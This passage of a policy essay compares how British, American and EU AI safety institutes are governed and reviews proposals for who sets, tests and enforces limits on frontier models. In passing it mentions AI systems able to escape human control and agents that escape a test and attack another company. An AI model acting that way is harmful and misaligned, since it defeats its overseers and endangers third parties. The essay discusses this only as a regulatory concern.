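The force has to report on the technology's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. President Trump said it would also coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations and companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the agreement that six companies signed with him on the day of the renaming order. They promised to monitor their models, set up internal teams to check their controls, and bring in outside auditors. The promises are voluntary, and the president called the approach "self-policing". The Associated Press reported that the administration has not said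 how it will check that the companies keep them. The centre would be an obvious choice to do the checking, but neither the force nor the accord gives it that job.

### What the renamings show about arm's length

The renamings might show that the institutes were never at arm's length from government, because ministers redirected them without legislation. Kyle's letter is the best evidence for this, since he wrote explicitly that he had instructed the institute. Lutnick's directives affected the centre's daily work more, because the centre had to renegotiate the terms on which developers gave it access to their models.

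A body can be independent even if the government can redirect it without legislation. The Treasury writes to the Bank of England every year to confirm or change the inflation target, without needing a new law. The Bank is still independent because the Treasury does not normally choose the interest rate. Telling an institute to study fraud and ignore bias is like changing the target. None of the renamings involved changing a finding about what a model can do, which would be more like choosing the rate.

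In Debelle and Fischer's terms, the renamings show that the institutes lack goal independence. The renamings are much weaker evidence about instrument independence, the freedom to choose tests and report the results, because an institute could still measure its subjects honestly if a minister chose them. The critics who fear that American officials will mute the centre's findings are worried about instrument independence, and their evidence is the reporting line to the White House, not the renamings.

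The institutes lack the kind of statute that governs the Bank. An act of Parliament gives the Treasury the power to define price stability and the Bank the job of pursuing it, so both have to work within the act. No act limited what Kyle could tell his institute to do. He could have used the same procedure to tell it to test only Chinese models or to stop testing for biological weapons.

The EU AI Office kept its name throughout this period. The AI Act sets out its main tasks, so a commissioner who wanted the Office to stop enforcing part of the Act would need the agreement of Parliament and the member states. This is consistent with legislation protecting a body's remit, but it is only one case, and the Commission had no new political majority that wanted to abandon the subject.

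The renamings matter to the charge of depoliticization mostly because they bear on its third premise, that the institutes are insulated from elected control. Ministers in London and Washington decided what the testers should work on, and the testers did it, so the premise is false about the institutes' remit.

### Security as the new justification

After the renamings, both governments justified much of the testing on national security grounds. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center has complained about secrecy and executive discretion, but his complaint concerns the later choice of Clayton and Michael to lead the Super Intelligence Force. He thinks the security framing overshadows AI's risks to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He told the Associated Press that decisions about model safety are "of immense public consequence" and that nobody is explaining them in public.

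The complaint fits Washington in 2026 well. Executive Order 14409 had already given the National Security Agency a classified benchmark, and now an intelligence chief was coordinating AI policy as a whole. Voters who think the government has the wrong priorities have trouble arguing with a threshold when they cannot read it.

The idea that the word "security" itself produces secrecy fits the renamings less well. The US centre kept publishing evaluations for a year after Lutnick gave it a security remit, and the reports of blocked assessments date from summer 2026. Britain's institute also put "security" in its name, but it published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and the technology secretary's successors later let it publish much bleaker judgements.

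The institute's new partners are a more plausible cause of reduced disclosure than its new name. Under the British Freedom of Information Act, anything an institute receives from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, is exempt from disclosure, and officials do not have to weigh the public interest. The National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ, so the more the institute works with the centre, the more of the institute's files are exempt, whether or not any minister wants to hide them. Tests of bias probably would not have involved a partner covered by this exemption.

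There is also a case for the security remit. Hacking and biological weapons are among the harms for which frontier models matter most, and intelligence agencies know more than NIST does about who might try to use them. A small body may test poorly if it tries to study every harm. But these are reasons for prioritizing some harms over others, and Kyle could have presented them to Parliament that way. Instead, he wrote that the change met "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute" and gave no evidence of what the public expected.

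Part of the US remit is plainly political, since it includes the aim of American "dominance" in international standards. The international network's name is a better example of a technical justification, because a government can join a project on measurement without telling its voters how it plans to use the measurements.

### Survival under a new label

The most favourable account of the 2025 change that day came from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that its president, Brad Carson, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Carson took this as a sign of support from both parties, and asked lawmakers to give the centre enough money and authority. An advocate who wants Congress to fund a body has good reason to stress that both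 parties like it, so his account was partly an attempt to build the support it described.

Events have supported much of it. The new administration had repealed the order behind the institute and could have closed the institute too. A year later the centre was still testing models and studying weapons and hacking risks, and it had signed agreements with more developers. The centre might have had more trouble surviving if Lutnick had kept the word "safety" in its name, since the vice president did not want to discuss safety, but nobody can test that.

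Carson's description leaves out how much the institute's purpose changed. Under Biden, it existed to support safe and trustworthy AI. Under Lutnick, its staff kept that mission but also had to promote American products and oppose foreign rules, goals that sometimes conflict with it. The centre was also still weak in November 2026, with little money and no permanent head.

The idea that a new name can protect an institute explains the second American renaming almost completely, since little besides the wording changed. It explains the British renaming poorly, because Labour had been in office for seven months by February 2025 and had planned to give the institute a statutory basis, so the institute faced no obvious threat that a new name would have averted. Kyle may instead have wanted to protect the institute's relations with American companies and officials.

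### Politicization and the missing debates

The Associated Press reports that critics worry the executive branch "might be politicizing decisions" about AI. "Politicizing" can mean two different things. A minister who says openly that her testers will study weapons before bias is making a political choice that voters can blame her for. This is politicization in Colin Hay's scheme, and it is what opponents of technocracy ask for. A minister who has the testers soften a finding about weapons also brings politics into the work, but voters cannot see her do it, so they will judge the issue on misleading evidence.

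Judged this way, Lutnick's renaming was in one respect more democratic than Kyle's. The president's party had campaigned against the old policy, the department attacked that policy when it announced the change, and anybody who disliked the new one knew whom to blame. Kyle made a similar choice but denied that it was one. His claim that the staff had always had these priorities meant that no minister had to explain why bias no longer belonged with the other risks. This was a small but clear case of a minister depoliticizing a decision.

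The American advantage is limited. Probably few people voted in 2024 because of the platform's sentence about an executive order on AI, and the platform did not mention the institute's remit or which tests to drop.

Neither Parliament nor Congress had to vote on what the institutes should study. Kyle promised to keep both Houses informed, and his letter gave Onwurah's committee something specific to question him about. But being told of the decision ten days later was a weak substitute for a chance to amend it. Congress could have objected through its control of the US centre's funding, but the renamings took effect without its consent.

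Executive Order 14434 gave the president's science adviser until 28 November 2026 to propose a legal definition of super intelligence, along with any changes to laws that mention AI. Only Congress can adopt the definition. Arnold & Porter note that a broader or narrower definition could change which products those laws cover, and that the order does not say whether the proposal will become public. A vote on the definition would settle what federal law calls the technology, but not whether the centre should study bias or loss of control. Members are more likely to address that question through the pending bills that would write the centre into law.

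## Proposals for dividing evidence, limits and enforcement

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked when a democracy may give power to officials whom voters cannot remove. He argued that legislators should insulate an agency from politics only if they can set it a clear goal, the public's preferences about that goal are reasonably settled, and the agency will not have to make large choices about who gains and who loses. He added other conditions, including that outside experts can judge the agency's work. When a task fails these tests, politicians can still hire experts, but they should keep control and answer for the results.

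### Tucker's tests and frontier AI

Legislators could meet the test about goals by writing specific rules. For example, a law could say that no model may double a novice's chance of completing certain laboratory tasks. Outside scientists could check whether the agency had applied that rule properly, and it would leave the agency much less to decide than an instruction to "keep AI safe", which would leave it almost everything.

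The test about preferences is the hardest to pass. When governments made their central banks independent in the 1990s, voters and the main parties in many countries remembered the inflation of the 1970s and did not want it back. Voters have no comparable experience of a disaster caused by a frontier model, and their leaders disagree. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, WSOC-TV reported. Two months later Burnham told MPs that the world had reached a tipping point. Leaders' opinions are only a rough guide to what voters want, but this disagreement suggests that preferences about AI risk are not settled.

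People agree more about particular harms. For example, hardly anyone wants a chatbot to help make anthrax. But they may still disagree about how long to delay a useful model to prevent this, or how many legitimate questions from biologists the model should refuse. Those choices also create winners and losers, which under the distribution test is another reason to leave them to politicians.

Tucker's tests restrict the insulation of decisions from politics, but they don't restrict regulation. Ministers can restrict models while the public is still making up its mind, as long as they answer for the restrictions. This addresses the objection that preferences may settle only after a catastrophe, and that a country can recover from a decade of inflation more easily than from an engineered pandemic.

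### Two British committees

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has proposed a division of labour that fits Tucker's tests fairly well. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs from three parties wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of the ten gaps they found in British safeguards was the lack of any definition of acceptable harm.

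Under the plan, ministers would set the limits, the UK institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the limits. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their claims with evidence, and a material change to a system would trigger a new assessment.

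This resembles the Bank of England's arrangement, except that the committee would assign testing and enforcement to separate bodies. One argument for separating them is that developers may show more to testers who cannot punish them. But if the law required the institute to pass its findings to the regulator, developers would probably treat the testers as enforcers anyway.

By custom, the government has until about 18 January 2027 to reply. Its earlier statements commit it to little. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the committee's chair in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to 10 Downing Street, Burnham said on 30 November that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". This is the same principle the committee set out, though he did not adopt its bill.

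Ministers have also promised legislation before. In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for new laws, included requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In January 2025 the government said it would shortly consult on binding rules and put the institute on a statutory footing. According to Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role". Developers might therefore still have been free to refuse a test even if ministers had kept that promise.

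The other committee, drawn from both Houses of Parliament, would let its regulator decide more. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published in September, covers far more than frontier models, including face recognition in public places and software that flags workers for disciplinary action. The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill and one independent regulator for all of this, with power to write codes of practice and punish companies. Its chair, Alex Sobel, said the regulator should "set policy, monitor performance" and enforce the rules, according to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). Under the Commons committee's plan, ministers would set the most contested part of that policy.

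Parliament would still set some limits itself. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use them, and the law would ban some uses. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) quotes one ban, which covers "very powerful AI systems" that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape human control. Somebody would have to decide which models fit that description, and the decision could determine whether companies may offer their best models in Britain.

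The government's reply was due by 14 November. On 17 November, Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, still described it as expected.

### The American bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a House Science Committee bill, would establish the US centre in law but give it almost no power. The draft of 16 June would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it in NIST. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. Testing agreements would stay voluntary, and the bill expressly denies the director any power to regulate or enforce.

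Information that a developer gives the centre would be exempt from disclosure, and the centre could publish it only with the developer's consent. No federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. This takes the argument from candour to its limit. Developers could be open with the testers because nothing they handed over could lead to a restriction, but officials might learn of a danger and have no lawful way to use that information.

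The bill has some advantages over the current arrangement. The centre would have to publish a definition of the systems it covers, whereas the NSA's benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified. The commerce secretary would send Congress a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and measures of success. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council, which might make it harder for the Commerce Department to suppress a finding, though publishing evaluations would remain optional.

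The committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year, twice the centre's current budget. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He is also working with the Democrat Lori Trahan on a wider draft that would add safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. If Congress does not pass the centre's bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill must be reintroduced.

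### Turning the institutes into regulators

ControlAI, a campaign group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wants the institutes to handle both testing and enforcement. The British version of ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes making the UK institute an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, data centres would need one above 10^17 operations per second, and companies would need one to build applications on a licensed model.

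A data centre at the data-centre threshold would take 10^25 / 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to train a model at the training threshold. The rule for data centres would therefore cover even sites that could train such a model only very slowly. This would make it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by splitting the work among several smaller sites.

The proposed AI Security Board would define the thresholds and could order a model shut down, so the same body would set limits and enforce them. The proposal sets some limits in advance, though: no AI system could surpass human intelligence in general tasks, and AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems. The second ban would prohibit something Anthropic and OpenAI now do every day. A legislature could reasonably choose that ban, but it would be among the largest economic choices any agency has had to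 enforce, and Tucker would want elected politicians to make it explicitly.

In the United States, ControlAI proposes moving the institute out of the Commerce Department. Commissioners from both parties would lead it, with staggered terms and Senate confirmation, and fees from the companies it regulates could fund it. The plan follows the Securities and Exchange Commission's model. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss its commissioners at will, so staggered terms would protect it much less than they once would have.

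### Asking the public

Some proposals would involve the public directly in choosing the limits. The Joint Committee wants a public consultation on which uses of AI to ban. Anyone can respond to a consultation, but companies and campaign groups have the most reason to. A citizens' panel avoids this problem because its members are chosen by lot. They spend time with experts and then make recommendations. In November 2023 the British campaign group Connected by Data convened a People's Panel of 11 people, who followed events around the first AI safety summit. They asked for a system of governance that makes citizens central to decisions about AI.

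Britain has used a larger panel for a similar problem. In 2002 the medicines body NICE set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to advise it on questions of value, such as whether a patient's age should matter. An AI panel could hear what the institute's tests can and can't measure, then discuss how much delay or lost research is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. Its answers would be useful evidence on Tucker's hardest test. If several separately chosen panels gave similar answers, ministers would have some reason to think that informed voters would agree. Widely varying answers would weaken the case for leaving the choice to an insulated agency.

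A panel has no mandate from voters, however, so Parliament would still have to adopt its advice. The UK set its limit on embryo research this way. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which included lay members as well as doctors and scientists, recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament put the limit into law in 1990, and an independent authority has licensed research within it since then. The limit could not be derived from biology alone, so legislators chose it with scientific advice, and the regulator did not have to decide the moral status of an embryo. But the process took eight years from the committee's appointment to the law, and the UK institute has existed for only three.

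### A hard case

A hypothetical case shows how the designs differ. Twelve days before a model's release, an institute reports the results of a trial with two groups of 20 novices. Eight of those who had the model's help completed a set of laboratory tasks relevant to making a pathogen, compared with four of those who worked without it. The developer says the difference is noise. The objection has some merit, because even if the model gave no help, a gap at least this large in favour of the group that used it would appear about 15 per cent of the time. The developer has also offered to build a large data centre, which ministers want.

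In Britain today, the developer of a frontier AI model decides whether to release it and can do so immediately. Ministers can truthfully say that they had no power to stop the release.

Under the Commons committee's plan, ministers would already have set a limit, for example that a model may not double a novice's chance of success. The trial result is exactly at that limit. The regulator could delay the release while an independent evaluator ran a bigger trial. The evaluator would need about 80 novices in each group to distinguish a success rate of 40 per cent from one of 20 per cent by the usual statistical standards, and the trial would probably take weeks. Because the developer has to substantiate its claim that the model is safe, any doubt would count against it.

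Ministers could still get their data centre by loosening the limit, and the wording of the act determines whether they would have to do so openly. If Parliament must approve any change, ministers will have to explain why they now accept a model they would have banned last month. If they can change the limit by letter the same day, they are in the same position as the minister in the earlier example, who grants the licence because the model is already finished.

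Under the Joint Committee's plan, the release date would matter less, since a high-risk model could not go on sale without approval. The regulator would judge the evidence, and the regulator would also judge whether doubling a novice's chances is too much, unless Parliament had written a limit into the act. This would protect the decision from ministers who want the investment, and it would also let them tell voters that the regulator decided.

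Under the American bill, the centre could warn the developer and the National Security Council, but the developer could go ahead anyway. The commerce secretary might then use export controls, as he did three days after the release of Fable 5. But the developer would argue that the trial result counts as information it had supplied, because the centre used the developer's own model to produce it. It would also argue that no government may use that result to regulate the company. A court might disagree, but the secretary would at least need to consider where else he could get evidence.

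ControlAI's board could stop the model fastest because it wouldn't need anyone's permission. The board would also have written the threshold, and neither version of the proposal includes a right of appeal. A citizens' panel could do nothing useful in twelve days, so it would matter only if it had helped choose the limit beforehand.

| Design | Who decides | How fast | Who can appeal | Who answers to voters |
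|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain today | The developer | At once | Nobody | Nobody |
| Commons committee | The regulator, within ministers' limit | Days for a delay, weeks for a new trial | Probably the developer and others with an interest, through the courts | Ministers, for the limit |
| Joint Committee | The regulator, within the act and its own codes | The release waits for approval | Probably the same | Parliament, for the act; ministers only indirectly |
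| American bill | The developer, unless the commerce secretary restricts the model | At once; days for a restriction | The developer, on narrow grounds | The president, if the finding becomes public |
| ControlAI | The board | At once | Not specified | Legislators, for creating the board |
| Citizens' panel | Nobody new; it advises on the limit | Months, in advance | Nobody | Whoever adopts its advice |

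Appeals in Britain would be less one-sided than in the EU, where outsiders can rarely challenge a decision. English courts can hear anyone with a "sufficient interest" in a public body's decision, which often includes campaign groups, so a group that thought the regulator too lenient could sue, as could a developer that thought it too strict. But judges normally ask whether a decision was lawful, and would be reluctant to say whether 40 novices were enough. A specialist tribunal could examine the evidence itself, as one already does in competition cases, though the developer might miss its release date while waiting for a ruling.

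### Slow ministers and captured regulators

The Commons committee's plan fails if ministers never set the limits, because the regulator would have nothing to enforce. There is reason to worry that they won't set them. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports that Sobel accused the government of lacking urgency and said a wait-and-see approach would lead it to notice growing risks late. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the commentator Tom Ough, who thought it reflected badly on Burnham that he needed a cyberattack and the institute's letter before he took AI seriously.

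Politicians can act quickly, though. Lutnick restricted Fable 5 within days because he already had the power and did not need a vote. Ministers take much longer to write general rules, which give companies something to oppose and bring ministers no immediate credit.

The Climate Change Act 2008 offers a partial remedy. Under the act, an independent committee advises on how much carbon Britain may emit over each five-year period. Ministers must set the figure by a deadline, with Parliament's approval, and must publish their reasons if they depart from the advice. A similar act for AI would force ministers to choose a limit, and would let voters see whether it was looser than the experts recommended. Ministers could still be lenient. A government that has campaigned on cheap energy or new data centres may have a mandate for that, and a scheme designed to meet Tucker's tests would hardly be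 democratic if it allowed only strict limits.

A separate regulator could also come under industry influence. The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) warned that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that would benefit them, and asked for stronger governance and transparency in the institute and its department to guard against capture. OpenAI now supports mandatory rules. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* points out that rich companies can absorb the cost of independent testing much more easily than their smaller rivals. That doesn't make the rules wrong, but it is a reason to ask who drafted them. Funding a regulator through industry fees, as ControlAI suggests for the United States, would free it from yearly budget fights but make it depend on the companies' continued business.

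The regulator would also need people who can run and judge these tests, but there are few of them, and the UK institute already competes with AI companies to hire them. If the regulator hired its own, it would be competing with the institute too. If it relied on the institute's findings, the institute would have much of the power without being responsible for the decision. Ludlam and colleagues add that the Joint Committee's version, with one regulator for every sector, could lack the specialist knowledge to understand how hospitals and law firms use AI.

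Whether such a regulator would repeat the insulation that critics already object to depends largely on how precise its limit is. If it were told to prevent "unacceptable" risk, it would be making the political choice itself, out of voters' reach. It would have less to decide if told to stop any model that doubles a novice's chances of success, although it would still choose the novices and the tasks for the trial. Publishing the trial's design before the result is known would make it harder to adjust those choices to suit a developer or a minister.

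### How fast a statute ages

Precise limits go out of date quickly. This may already be happening to the EU's training threshold, which ControlAI also uses. A 2023 law that listed the dangers known at the time might have left out agents that escape from a test and attack another company. Because no statute defined the institute's job, it could respond quickly to such surprises, but a minister could also remove bias from its remit by announcement.

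According to Rijo, the Joint Committee prefers to put broad principles in the act and the details in codes that the regulator can update faster. The American bill lets the centre's director revise the definition of a covered system, and the whole section would expire after five years. The expiry date would make Congress revisit the subject, but if Congress could not agree on a renewal, the centre would lose its statutory basis.

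Each of these solutions gives up some control. A regulator that can rewrite a code in a month can also loosen it in a month, without a vote. Tucker proposed that legislators decide in advance what happens in an emergency or at the edge of an agency's mandate. For AI, an act could let the regulator restrict a model for, say, 60 days if a new danger is discovered. The restriction would then lapse unless ministers put a new limit before Parliament. Developers would face some uncertainty, but ministers could not leave the choice with the regulator indefinitely.

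Some limits may be worth fixing in statute. Scientists who have asked to study embryos for longer than 14 days have had to make their case to Parliament, because the regulator cannot change the limit.
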